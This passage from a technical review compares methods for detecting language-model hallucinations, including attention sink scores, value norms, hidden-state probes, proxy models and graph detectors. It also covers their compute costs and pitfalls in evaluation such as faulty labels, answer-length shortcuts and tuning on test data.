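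A sink can be relevant even if its coefficient is zero. If two heads have nearly the same sink scores, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps may change with the training data. The researchers also used SHAP, a method that measures how much each feature changes individual predictions. SHAP spread the importance over more scores, but the ones it ranked highest largely overlapped with those the $\ell_1$ probe kept.

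The paper compares layers by adding up the absolute values of the coefficients in each layer. The middle and final layers had the largest totals. Because the totals ignore the signs of the coefficients, they don't show whether hallucinations coincide with more or less attention to sinks. They also depend on the scale of the scores. A tenth-ranked score that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 needs a coefficient 40 times as large as a top score that varies between 0.5 and 0.9 to have the same effect on the prediction. Standardising the scores before training would make the coefficients comparable.

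### The evidence for the value-norm claim

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz write that the probe relies more on sinks whose value vectors have large norms. They call such sinks "computationally active", because a token with a large attention weight and a long value vector can strongly affect many head outputs. Their evidence is a plot for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open. One line shows the average difference in attention-output norm between hallucinated and correct answers at each layer, for tokens important to the probe. The other shows the probe's total coefficients in each layer. Both lines peak in the middle layers.

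This plot doesn't measure value norms. A head's output can become longer without any change in the value vectors, for example if a sink with a short value vector receives less attention. Take again the sink with a weight of 0.9 and a projected value norm of 0.2, at right angles to the other tokens' average vector of norm 1. The output has a norm of 0.206, and each of these changes alone raises it to 0.256:

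| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The sink's attention weight falls | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The sink's value vector gets longer | 0.200 | 0.262 |
| The other tokens' average vector gets longer | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Only the second change fits the claim. The first implies that hallucinations coincide with less attention to the sink. The third can happen because the other value vectors point in more similar directions.

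The position at which they measured the output is also a problem. A sink's value vector contributes to the head outputs at later positions, where other tokens attend to the sink. The output at the sink's own position is a weighted sum of the value vectors the sink attends to. If the plot shows the output at each important token's position, as their description suggests, it mostly reflects what that token received rather than what it contributed to later tokens.

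The value norm of the main sink, the BOS token, can't differ between correct and hallucinated answers if every text begins with that token. In a left-to-right model, later tokens can't affect the first one, so its value vector in a given head is the same in every text. The same applies to all the tokens of a fixed instruction at the start of every prompt. The probe could still rely more on heads in which the BOS token has a longer value vector, but testing that requires comparing heads, and the plot only compares answers.

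Another reason the agreement between the two lines is weak evidence is that many other quantities, such as the norm of the hidden state or the entropy of the attention weights, might peak in the same layers. A probe has more signal to use in layers where hallucinated and correct answers differ, and the first line measures only one such difference. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz note that the association doesn't hold in some layers and that sink scores don't establish that sinks cause hallucinations.

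### Which sinks could have long value vectors

The claim doesn't have to conflict with the finding that sinks usually have short value vectors, because SinkProbe's top $k$ includes many tokens that most studies would not call sinks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest score in a head almost always belongs to a prompt token, typically BOS, and the second-highest usually belongs to a prompt token too. Lower-ranked scores belong to answer tokens more often, especially on GSM8K, but many still belong to prompt tokens on NQ-Open and TruthfulQA.

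If the lower-ranked tokens are ordinary, their value vectors should be of ordinary length too. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz found that the most frequent top-ranked tokens in both prompts and answers were special tokens, spaces, punctuation and simple markers of the answer format. They did not publish coefficients for each rank, so we can't tell how much the $\ell_1$ probe relies on the lower-ranked scores. Even heavy reliance would show only that the lower-ranked tokens have longer value vectors than BOS, not that those vectors are "atypically large", which is what the researchers suggest.

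Some of the lower-ranked tokens may be included only because scores near the end of a text average very few weights. In a hypothetical head, each token gives 0.4 of its attention to the first token, 0.4 to itself and 0.2 to the previous token. In a text of 200 tokens, the first token has a sink score of about 0.40. The last token also scores 0.40, because its score is just its self-attention. The second-last token scores $(0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30$, the third-last 0.20 and the fourth-last 0.15. With $k = 5$, four of the five features come from the end of the answer, although none of those tokens attracts attention from many others.

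This effect would also explain why the shift towards answer tokens is strongest on GSM8K, where models write out their solutions. A short answer to a trivia question has too few tokens to fill many of the top ranks. Excluding the last ten or so tokens from the ranking would show how much of the shift comes from real sinks and how much from the averaging.

Genuine sinks with ordinary value norms do exist in vision models, where they can work as broadcast sinks. To recognise them, Fesser and colleagues measured the stable rank of a head's outputs as well as the value norms. If the singular values of the matrix of outputs are $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

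$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{s_1^2}$$

A stable rank close to 1 means that the outputs at different positions are nearly multiples of the same vector. A computationally active sink that dominates its head should have a value vector of at least ordinary length and produce outputs with a stable rank near 1. Both conditions are needed because a sink with a very short value vector can also produce outputs that are multiples of one vector, but much smaller.

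Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz argue that active sinks compress the tokens' representations and make the model rely on what it learned in training instead of the input. Fesser and colleagues' analysis weakens the first part of this argument. If a head adds the same vector to every token, the differences between the tokens don't change:

$$(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$$

A sink that distributes the same information to every position therefore doesn't have to make the representations less varied.

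### Tests that would settle the claim

The most direct test is to measure the value norms of the tokens whose scores the probe uses. For each score with a non-zero coefficient, the token's projected value norm is divided by the median in the same head. If the claim is right, these ratios should be higher than those for scores of equal rank whose coefficients are zero. The test requires no new detector, but it should include several training runs, because the $\ell_1$ penalty can result in different selections among similar scores.

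A second test would use norm-weighted sink scores as features. The norm of a token's projected value vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so the weighted score is a simple product:

$$\frac{1}{T-j+1} \sum_{i=j}^{T} a_{ij} \lVert u_j \rVert = \sigma_j \lVert u_j \rVert$$

If the four tokens of the example map have norms of 0.1, 1, 1 and 1, their scores change from 0.775, 0.133, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.078, 0.133, 0.2 and 0.1. The first token drops from first place to last, so weighting by the norms changes which tokens are in the top $k$ as well as their scores. To separate these effects, one version of the test should choose the tokens by their ordinary sink scores and then multiply those scores by the norms.

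In that version, the BOS token adds no new information, because its norm is constant in each head and logistic regression can cancel a constant by changing the coefficient. Any improvement would have to come from other tokens. Randomly reassigning the norms among the tokens of a head would show whether the improvement depends on each token having its own norm. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because weighting adds little information in heads where ordinary tokens have almost equal norms.

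*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a related experiment on vision-language models. A linear probe given one "value norm" per head performed close to chance in most settings. However, the paper uses the same symbol for the vector whose norm is taken and for the head's full output, so the feature may be the norm of the head output rather than of a value vector. If so, the result suggests that output norms alone contain little information about hallucinations in these models, which would be another reason to doubt the evidence from SinkProbe's plot. The experiment doesn't test whether norms are useful in combination with sink scores.

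Value norms also don't reliably identify sinks in every model. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), value norms separate visual sinks from other image tokens in Pixtral and in models built on Qwen3, but not reliably in Gemma-4. A test of the value-norm claim should therefore select sinks by the attention they receive, then measure their value norms.

Neither of the two tests on language models can show that sinks cause hallucinations. For that, one has to change a sink while the model is answering and see whether it hallucinates more or less often. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* describes separate changes to a sink's attention and to its value vector in image generators. To reduce the attention gradually, one adds $\ln \eta$ to the sink's score before softmax, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. This changes a weight of $a$ to

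$$a' = \frac{\eta a}{1 - a + \eta a}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the weight falls to 0.82, and the other tokens split the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. One can set the value vector to zero, or replace it with the average of all tokens' value vectors or a mixture of that average and the original.

Such a test also needs a measure of the model's tendency to hallucinate. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses a difference in log-likelihood to measure how much a vision-language model favours the hallucinated answer. It replaces one head's activation with the activation from a run without conflicting information. If the model then favours the hallucinated answer less, the head's original activation was driving the hallucination. To test the value-norm claim, one would replace only the sink's term in the head output.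 For the BOS token, this would change only the token's attention weight, because its value vector is the same in both runs.

One can even create a sink with a long value vector. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that eight random image tokens took 91 to 97% of the attention within the image when given the key of the text's main sink, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length. In a language model, one could copy the BOS token's key to an ordinary token in the answer and leave that token's value vector unchanged. As a control, one could copy the key and also shorten the value vector to the length of BOS's. If computationally active sinks cause hallucinations, the first change should increase hallucinations more than the control does.

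## Choosing between attention maps and full activations

The SinkProbe evaluation included only attention-based detectors, so it can't show whether attention maps are the best input. A detector can also use value norms, head outputs or hidden states. The table compares these inputs for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

| Input | What it registers | What it misses | Size in Qwen3-8B |
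|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Where each head draws from, and how concentrated its attention is | What the tokens supply | 1,152 weights for each pair of tokens |
| Maps with value norms | Also the length of the term each token adds | The direction of each term | As above, plus 1,152 projected norms per token |
| Head outputs | The length and direction of what each head adds | Which tokens supplied it | 147,456 numbers per token |
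| Hidden states | The accumulated result of attention and the feed-forward networks | Which tokens it came from | 4,096 numbers per token and layer |

An attention map is a poor guide to errors that don't change where the model attends. If a model finds the right sentence but writes 1912 instead of 1921, its heads may attend to much the same tokens as they would for the correct date, but the hidden states at the wrong digits would still differ.

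Attention features can improve a detector that already uses hidden states. In principle, the hidden states of all tokens contain everything in the maps, because each layer computes its queries and keys from them, but a simple probe can't recover the maps. An attention score multiplies one token's vector by another's, which logistic regression can't do. Most probes also receive the hidden states of just one layer, averaged over the answer or taken from its last token.

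All these inputs require access to a model's internals, which an online service that returns only text does not provide. With an open model, hidden states are the easiest to get because any ordinary run computes them. The value vectors are in the KV cache, but fast attention software discards the attention weights.

Attention features are easier to describe than hidden states. A coefficient on an attention feature can show, for example, that hallucinations coincide with less attention to the context in a particular head, but a coefficient on one of the 4,096 entries of a hidden state has no such plain meaning. Still, describing what a head does does not by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer.

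### Adding attention features to hidden states

Volodichev and colleagues tested whether attention features improve a detector that already has other signals. They used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as proxies, each of which processed a context, a question and an answer written by another model. They kept the proxies frozen and trained only a logistic regression on the proxies' internal quantities to recognise answers that the context did not support. The answers came from RAGTruth QA, HaluBench and TRIVIA+, three benchmarks of answers based on supplied texts.

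Volodichev and colleagues computed seven light attention statistics describing the largest weight, the entropy, the attention to the first token and the effective support. The effective support, $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, equals $n$ when $n$ tokens share the attention equally. They averaged these statistics over 1 to 32 induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. As a heavier alternative, they took the largest sink scores of every head in every layer and compressed them to 64 numbers. They also compressed the hidden states of one middle layer to 64 numbers and took nine more numbers from the proxy's next-token probabilities.

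The table gives F1 followed by ROC-AUC. The probe results are averages over the four proxies.

| Input | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.446 / 0.772 | 0.642 / 0.660 | 0.541 / 0.686 |
| Light attention statistics | 0.548 / 0.848 | 0.631 / 0.644 | 0.532 / 0.652 |
| Sink scores of all heads | 0.586 / 0.873 | 0.746 / 0.843 | 0.634 / 0.790 |
| Hidden states | 0.560 / 0.863 | 0.729 / 0.827 | 0.642 / 0.793 |
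| Hidden states and light statistics | 0.591 / 0.868 | 0.729 / 0.828 | 0.634 / 0.791 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | 0.573 / 0.868 | 0.759 / 0.855 | 0.655 / 0.808 |
| Best of nine prompted models | 0.623 / 0.909 | 0.755 / 0.859 | 0.655 / 0.786 |

Adding attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and proxy, and never significantly lowered it. Four of the six are the RAGTruth QA results, where the light statistics improved a detector based on next-token probabilities. They also improved the hidden-state detector on that benchmark, but only with the smallest and largest proxies, by 0.080 and 0.043. The other two are HaluBench with the 4B and 8B proxies, where sink scores raised the hidden-state detector's F1 by 0.035 and 0.050.

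Attention features significantly improved on hidden states in only four combinations. Adding the light statistics to a detector that already used both hidden states and next-token probabilities made no significant difference. Volodichev and colleagues did not add sink scores to that detector.

Finding no significant losses is weak evidence that attention features do no harm. Each test set had only 150 to 546 groups of related answers, so moderate gains or losses could fail to reach significance. For example, adding sink scores to hidden states lowered F1 by a nonsignificant 0.030 with the 1.7B proxy on RAGTruth QA.

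On their own, sink scores beat the light statistics in all 12 combinations, in both F1 and ROC-AUC. But sink scores cover every head and give the classifier 64 inputs instead of seven, so the comparison doesn't show that sinks are more informative than entropy. When added to hidden states, sink scores were the better addition on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ with every proxy, while the light statistics were better on RAGTruth QA with three of the four proxies.

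Sink scores alone also beat hidden states alone in 8 of the 12 combinations, by either measure. This is notable because sink scores contain no value vectors, but they came from all layers, while the hidden states came from only one. Volodichev and colleagues also left value norms out of their features, so we can't tell from their results whether norms would have helped.

### Other direct comparisons

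*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for hidden states. Aiersilan tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with weights rounded to 4 bits so that the models fit on a small graphics card. The models processed true and false answers from four benchmarks. Linear probes on the hidden state of the last answer token reached a ROC-AUC of 0.904 to 1.000 in the best layer, compared with 0.489 to 0.941 for the entropy of that token's attention.

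But this comparison favored the probe. The probe learned a coefficient for each of several thousand numbers, whereas the attention score was a single number, the entropy averaged over the heads of one layer, and involved no training. Aiersilan also tried the probe on every layer but the entropy on only three. The results show that average entropy is a weak substitute for a trained probe, but they don't show that attention maps contain little information.

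Entropy worked well only on HaluEval-QA, where the input includes the evidence for the answer. There, first-layer entropy gave a ROC-AUC of 0.866 to 0.941, and attention was more scattered for hallucinated answers. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant evidence when that evidence supports the answer. Answer length could also contribute, since Volodichev and colleagues found that length alone gives 0.970 on HaluEval.

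The two kinds of input performed much more similarly when the task was to find where a hallucination begins. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to identify the first token of each hallucinated passage written by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative than ROC-AUC when the target is rare. Guessing would score 0.024. A detector based on attention features scored 0.371, and one based on hidden states scored 0.362. When a different model, Gemma 2, processed the same text, attention features scored 0.407 and hidden states 0.471.

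These results come from one training run, and the choice of layers mattered more than the difference between the inputs. Replacing the selected layers with random ones raised a simpler hidden-state probe's score from 0.330 to 0.380, above the attention detector's score.

Head outputs fall between attention maps and full activations, because they include the value vectors but not the feed-forward network. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes on the output of the best single head and on the last layer's hidden state. Averaged over three question-answering tasks, the hidden state did better with three models, by 4.0 to 13.7 ROC-AUC points on a 100-point scale. The head output did better with Gemma-2B, by 3.3 points, and with Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.5. One head's output has far fewer dimensions than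 the hidden state (128 against 4,096 in Llama-7B), so these results are weak evidence of how well the outputs of all heads together would do.

### Detecting another model's hallucinations

A proxy makes internal signals usable even when the generator is closed. This works for detecting unsupported answers because checking an answer against its context requires only the text of both. A proxy can't show whether the generator was unsure of a fact that is missing from the context.

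*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used only hidden states to detect hallucinations. The method averaged the hidden states of one middle layer over the answer tokens, reduced the result to 512 numbers and trained a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth. On 2,700 test answers by six generators, the ROC-AUC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter proxy model and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller proxy took 60 milliseconds per answer and the larger 198. In control tests, leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the ROC-AUC by about 0.02.

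On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, their probes scored 0.858 to 0.870, close to the 0.855 to 0.869 that Volodichev and colleagues found for hidden states. The two studies used different proxies and training sets, so the agreement suggests that this kind of probe gives fairly stable results on the benchmark.

Asking the proxy directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims worked much worse. Rathmayr and colleagues measured ROC-AUC values from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. The size of this gap depends on the prompt. Volodichev and colleagues reached 0.814 on RAGTruth QA with the best of four prompts for Qwen3-8B, about 0.06 below their probe that used sink scores and hidden states. Their best prompted model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.909, higher than any of their probes. Some of the probes still had a higher F1, since F1 also depends on the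 chosen threshold.

A proxy can be smaller than the generator. Gupta and Buscaldi used SmolLM2 to find where hallucinations begin in text by Mistral-7B. SmolLM2's best score was 0.242, compared with 0.221 for Mistral's own hidden states, but the test contained only 57 tokens where a hallucination begins, so the two are best treated as equal.

A hidden-state probe also depends on how the proxy runs. ROC-AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different numerical precision in training and testing. Anyone who compresses the proxy to save memory should therefore retrain the probe on the compressed version.

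### Learning from activation tensors and attention graphs

A probe on one layer discards most of what the model computed. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, keep the hidden states of all layers and tokens in one block of numbers, called an activation tensor. Their detector, ACT-ViT, applies a vision transformer to the tensor as if it were an image, with layers and tokens as the two sides and the entries of each hidden state in place of colours. ACT-ViT can also be trained on several language models together.

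Full activation tensors are large. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, 100 tokens produce about 10 million numbers. ACT-ViT reduces every answer to a fixed number of tokens, 100 by default, by keeping the largest values. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared 100 tokens with 20 on short answers by Qwen2.5-7B. With new questions in the test set, using 100 tokens raised the ROC-AUC from 85.4 to 85.7 on TruthfulQA and from 82.8 to 84.1 on TyDiQA-GP, but used five times the storage. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

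Much of the tensor may be redundant. *ActMap* (2026) summarises the hidden states in a fixed-size map, with layers along one side and groups of entries along the other. It reports the same performance as learning from the full tensor, with 67 times less data, when the training and test answers come from the same task and model.

Attention graphs can combine both kinds of input. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, represent each token as a node and draw a link wherever one token attends to another. A link carries the attention weights of all heads and layers. A node carries the token's attention to itself and, optionally, its hidden state. Their detector, CHARM, is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours:

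$$h_i' = f\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j} g(h_i, h_j, a_{ij}, p_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the node's current vector, $a_{ij}$ is the list of attention weights on the link, and $p_{ij}$ marks whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or the answer. Training determines the functions $f$ and $g$. An average or a maximum can replace the sum.

This formula can reproduce the lookback ratio. The function $g$ can put attention weights on prompt tokens in one entry and those on answer tokens in another. The sum adds up each entry separately, and $f$ divides each total by its number of tokens and computes the ratio. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate the features of Lookback Lens and LLM-Check as closely as desired. It can also learn other combinations, and they report that it consistently outperformed these and other leading methods. Adding hidden states sometimes helped with hallucinations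 that did not concern a supplied context, which is consistent with the limits of attention maps.

To save time, CHARM can drop links whose weights are all below a threshold. In the four-token map from the section on features, a threshold of 0.15 removes two of the six links between different tokens and keeps every link to the sink. Frasca and colleagues found that CHARM still performed well with links removed this way. But the threshold applies only to weights, so it would keep a link to a sink with a very short value vector and could drop a link to a token that contributes more.

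### Attention probes that do not use attention maps

Several papers use the term "attention probe" for a detector that never receives the language model's attention weights. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026), the probe has an attention mechanism of its own. It averages the hidden states $h_j$ of the prompt with weights it has learned to compute:

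$$\hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

The vector $q$ is learned when the probe is trained, and the weights $\alpha_j$ show which prompt tokens are useful for predicting an error. A token can have a large $\alpha_j$ even if the model's attention heads give it little weight. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report gains of up to 23.1 ROC-AUC points over a linear probe on averaged hidden states. These gains are evidence that this method combines hidden states better than averaging does, but they are not evidence for using attention maps.

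The "cross-layer attention probing" of Suresh and colleagues applies the same idea to layers. It uses a small transformer to combine the last token's hidden states from every layer, treated as a sequence. When both were trained on the same answers, it beat a linear probe on the last layer for all five models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The study also includes a probe on "attention head activations", which are head outputs. These methods differ in whether the probe's input is the model's own attention weights $a_{ij}$ or vectors.

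### The cost of attention features

Many statistics need neither a stored map nor a second pass, because FlashAttention can keep running totals for them as it works through a row. Suppose the exponentials of a row's scores are 2 and 6 for two prompt tokens and 8 for an answer token. The software adds up all three for the softmax denominator, 16, and can keep a separate total for the prompt, 8. The prompt's share is 8/16 = 0.5. The denominator is unknown until the last tile, but that doesn't matter because the division comes at the end. (Real software also rescales the totals to avoid very large numbers.)

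Entropy needs one more running total. If $Z_i$ is the softmax denominator of row $i$, then $\ln a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln Z_i$, and since the weights sum to 1,

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\,(s_{ij} - \ln Z_i) = \ln Z_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

Sink scores need the second pass described in the previous section, since every row in a column has its own denominator. Suppose a token's exponentials are 4 in two rows whose denominators turn out to be 5 and 40. Its weights are 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. A running total of 8 can't be converted into 0.9 afterwards, because the two fours need different divisors. Volodichev and colleagues sort the statistics by the extra work each requires in their software:

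| Statistic | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Entropy, prompt share, largest weight, effective support | Running totals only |
| Attention to itself, to the previous token or to the first token | One score per row and statistic, calculated again |
| Sink scores of all tokens | Every score in the answer's rows, calculated again |
| Topological divergence | The stored map for the answer's rows |

The first token's sink score thus takes little compute, because the token's position is known in advance. Only a search for sinks at unknown positions needs the second pass.

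The overhead for Qwen3-8B falls from 16% at 2,000 tokens to 1.4% at 35,000, partly because it includes a fixed delay of about 60 milliseconds. Such a delay adds proportionally more to the running time of a small model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the statistics add about 170% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 6% at 35,000, although the total at 2,000 tokens is still less than 100 milliseconds.

The stored statistics take 22.5 kibibytes per answer token in Qwen3-8B (five four-byte numbers for each of 1,152 heads), or about 4.4 mebibytes for a 200-token answer. Keeping all the maps for an 8,400-token text would take 152 gibibytes. A hidden-state probe needs less storage than the statistics, since one layer takes 8 kibibytes per token at two bytes per number and the software can keep a running average across tokens.

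Value norms would add little to these costs. The squared norm of a projected value vector is

$$\lVert v_j W_O \rVert^2 = v_j \,(W_O W_O^{\top})\, v_j^{\top}$$

In Qwen3-8B, the matrix in brackets is 128 × 128 and is the same for every text, so the software can compute it once per head. Multiplying the ordinary sink score by the norm then gives the norm-weighted score. The norm-weighted attention to the prompt, $\sum_j a_{ij} \lVert u_j \rVert$ over the prompt tokens, can also be kept as a running total, without a second pass. Volodichev and colleagues did not implement either of these measures.

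The software computes the statistics for a finished answer and doesn't yet support computing them token by token during generation. A system that has to stop a hallucination mid-sentence would need a different implementation.

### Which input to use

For an open-weight model with labelled answers, hidden states from a middle layer are the best starting point, because they need almost no extra compute and performed well in every direct comparison. Next-token probabilities also need no extra compute. Attention features are worth adding if they improve the detector on validation data. When time is short, the attention statistics that need little compute are the ones to try first, and sink scores are worth trying if there is enough compute for a second pass. Attention to the context helps little if the errors are wrong facts rather than departures from a supplied text, and the generator's own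 hidden states are then the more natural input.

When the generator is closed, a small open model can serve as a proxy to check answers against a supplied context. Proxies with 3 or 4 billion parameters performed nearly as well as the largest ones. A proxy can check facts outside that context only against its own knowledge. Training a probe requires labelled answers, so without them, prompting a strong model is the better option.

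Attention maps for long documents are too large to store, but hidden states and the statistics in the first two rows of the cost table still take little space. Even at 35,000 tokens, the second pass takes little compute. It makes sense to compute sink scores only from the answer's rows, because otherwise thousands of prompt tokens dominate the average. Rathmayr and colleagues truncated their inputs at 4,096 tokens, so their accuracy figures don't apply to longer documents.

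If users need to know which part of an answer is suspect, a linear probe on averaged hidden states has a useful property. Its score before conversion to a probability is exactly the average of the scores of the $R$ answer tokens:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} h_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} \left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

One can highlight the tokens that raised the probe's score, though a probe trained on whole answers may not locate errors precisely. Neither this probe nor a raw attention map is enough to show which part of the context led to the answer. Contribution weights can suggest candidate passages, and deleting a passage and rerunning the model shows whether the answer depended on it.

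## Checking a detector before relying on it

A detector's benchmark score can be high because of faulty labels, shortcuts in the data or settings tuned on the test answers. Even a sound score may not hold if the kind of text changes, hallucinations become rarer or the model is updated. The checks below follow the order in which these problems arise, from labelling the answers to using the detector.

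### Labels

Many studies label an answer by measuring how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common rule uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both, and counts answers below 0.3 as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule and a language model acting as judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the verdicts of three human annotators. The test used 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open. The humans marked 70 answers as hallucinated, a number that follows from the published precision and recall, as do the counts in this table:

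| Labelled by | Flagged as hallucinated | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 | 0.142 |

The agreement figures match Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ROUGE-L wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. Extra words lower the ROUGE-L score, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were correct. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these error rates don't apply to a random sample.

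Labelling errors can lower or raise a detector's score. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's output, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With the judge's error rates in the table, $\alpha$ is 0.26 and $\beta$ is 0.03, and a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.78. But if the detector and the labels both respond to length, the measured score can be too high. Using a model's perplexity to detect Mistral's hallucinations on NQ-Open gave a ROC-AUC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. (The published "drop" of 45.9% divides the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%.)

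A large change in the score after relabelling is the main warning sign. Anyone testing a detector should have people label a few hundred randomly chosen answers and report how well those labels agree with the automatic ones. Refusals should be labelled separately. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, so a detector's score could rise because it recognises the phrase "I don't know".

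The evaluation should also report which answers it left out. For example, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* leaves out answers that the judge could not verify. A detector in use will still have to classify such answers, and they may be harder than the rest.

### Shortcuts

A detector can rank answers well without checking them against anything. In the HaluEval part of HaluBench, supported answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences, so length alone almost separates them. Volodichev and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the words of the answer, without the question or the context. It used TF–IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in the answer and rare in the rest of the data, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.842 on unfiltered HaluBench.

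To remove most of this shortcut, they kept equal numbers of supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length, which left 1,108 of the 10,000. The table compares the ROC-AUC of text-only baselines on the filtered data with that of the attention features from the previous section, whose results are averaged over the four proxies.

| Input | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
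| Number of characters in the answer | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.598 |
| Words of the answer | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Light attention statistics | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.652 |
| Sink scores of all heads | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.790 |

A ROC-AUC of 0.644 is better than chance but below the 0.663 of the text-only classifier. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, the light statistics alone show no advantage over a classifier that reads only the answer, while the sink scores show a clear one. Any detector should therefore at least be compared with a text-only baseline on the same test answers.

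Answer length also predicts hallucinations on other datasets. For two models on three question-answering datasets, *The Illusion of Progress* reports ROC-AUCs of 0.721 and 0.713 for the average length of several sampled answers. Eigenscore, a detector that compares the hidden states of several answers, had ROC-AUCs of 0.747 and 0.694, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. Models may write more when they lack the facts, so length can be a legitimate signal, but measuring it doesn't require access to a model's internals.

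One can check how much a detector adds beyond answer length by comparing only answers of similar length. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for their hidden-state probe on RAGTruth, where length alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.664. When they divided the answers into ten groups by length and compared answers only within each group, the probe's ROC-AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

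A detector can also score well by recognizing the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the descriptions written from structured data, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that labeled every description hallucinated and everything else correct had a ROC-AUC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention to the context with a measure of how much the feed-forward networks change the prediction, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version.

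When tested on each task separately, the first version of ReDeEP scored 0.395 on descriptions, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries, all well below its overall score. The largest probe of Rathmayr and colleagues depended less on the mix of tasks. It averaged 0.859 over the three tasks, compared with 0.894 when the answers from all tasks were pooled.

A detector's scores may reflect how difficult a question is rather than whether the answer is wrong. Van Dijk computed attention features from the prompt alone and still obtained a ROC-AUC of 0.767 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.871 for features of the answer. The prompt signal is useful for deciding when to distrust a model, but it can't show which of two answers to the same question is wrong. To test whether a detector can, one can sample several answers to each question and compare its scores for the correct and wrong ones.

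### Tuning and comparison

A detector looks better than it is when its $k$, layer or set of heads is chosen by scores on the test answers, as SinkProbe's $k$ was. In cross-validation, repeating the choice within every training part and using each held-out part only once avoids this bias. The bias appears as a drop in performance on answers that were not used to make the choice.

Rathmayr and colleagues measured this drop for their probe combined with a detector that marks unsupported words. They tried 84 settings on a random half of the test answers, scored the best one on the other half, and repeated this for 400 random halves. On average, the best setting's ROC-AUC was 0.002 lower on the second half than on the first, and its F1 was 0.007 lower. The drop was small because they had 2,700 test answers and the settings performed similarly. It can be larger in a test with a few hundred answers,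 where methods may differ by no more than 0.01.

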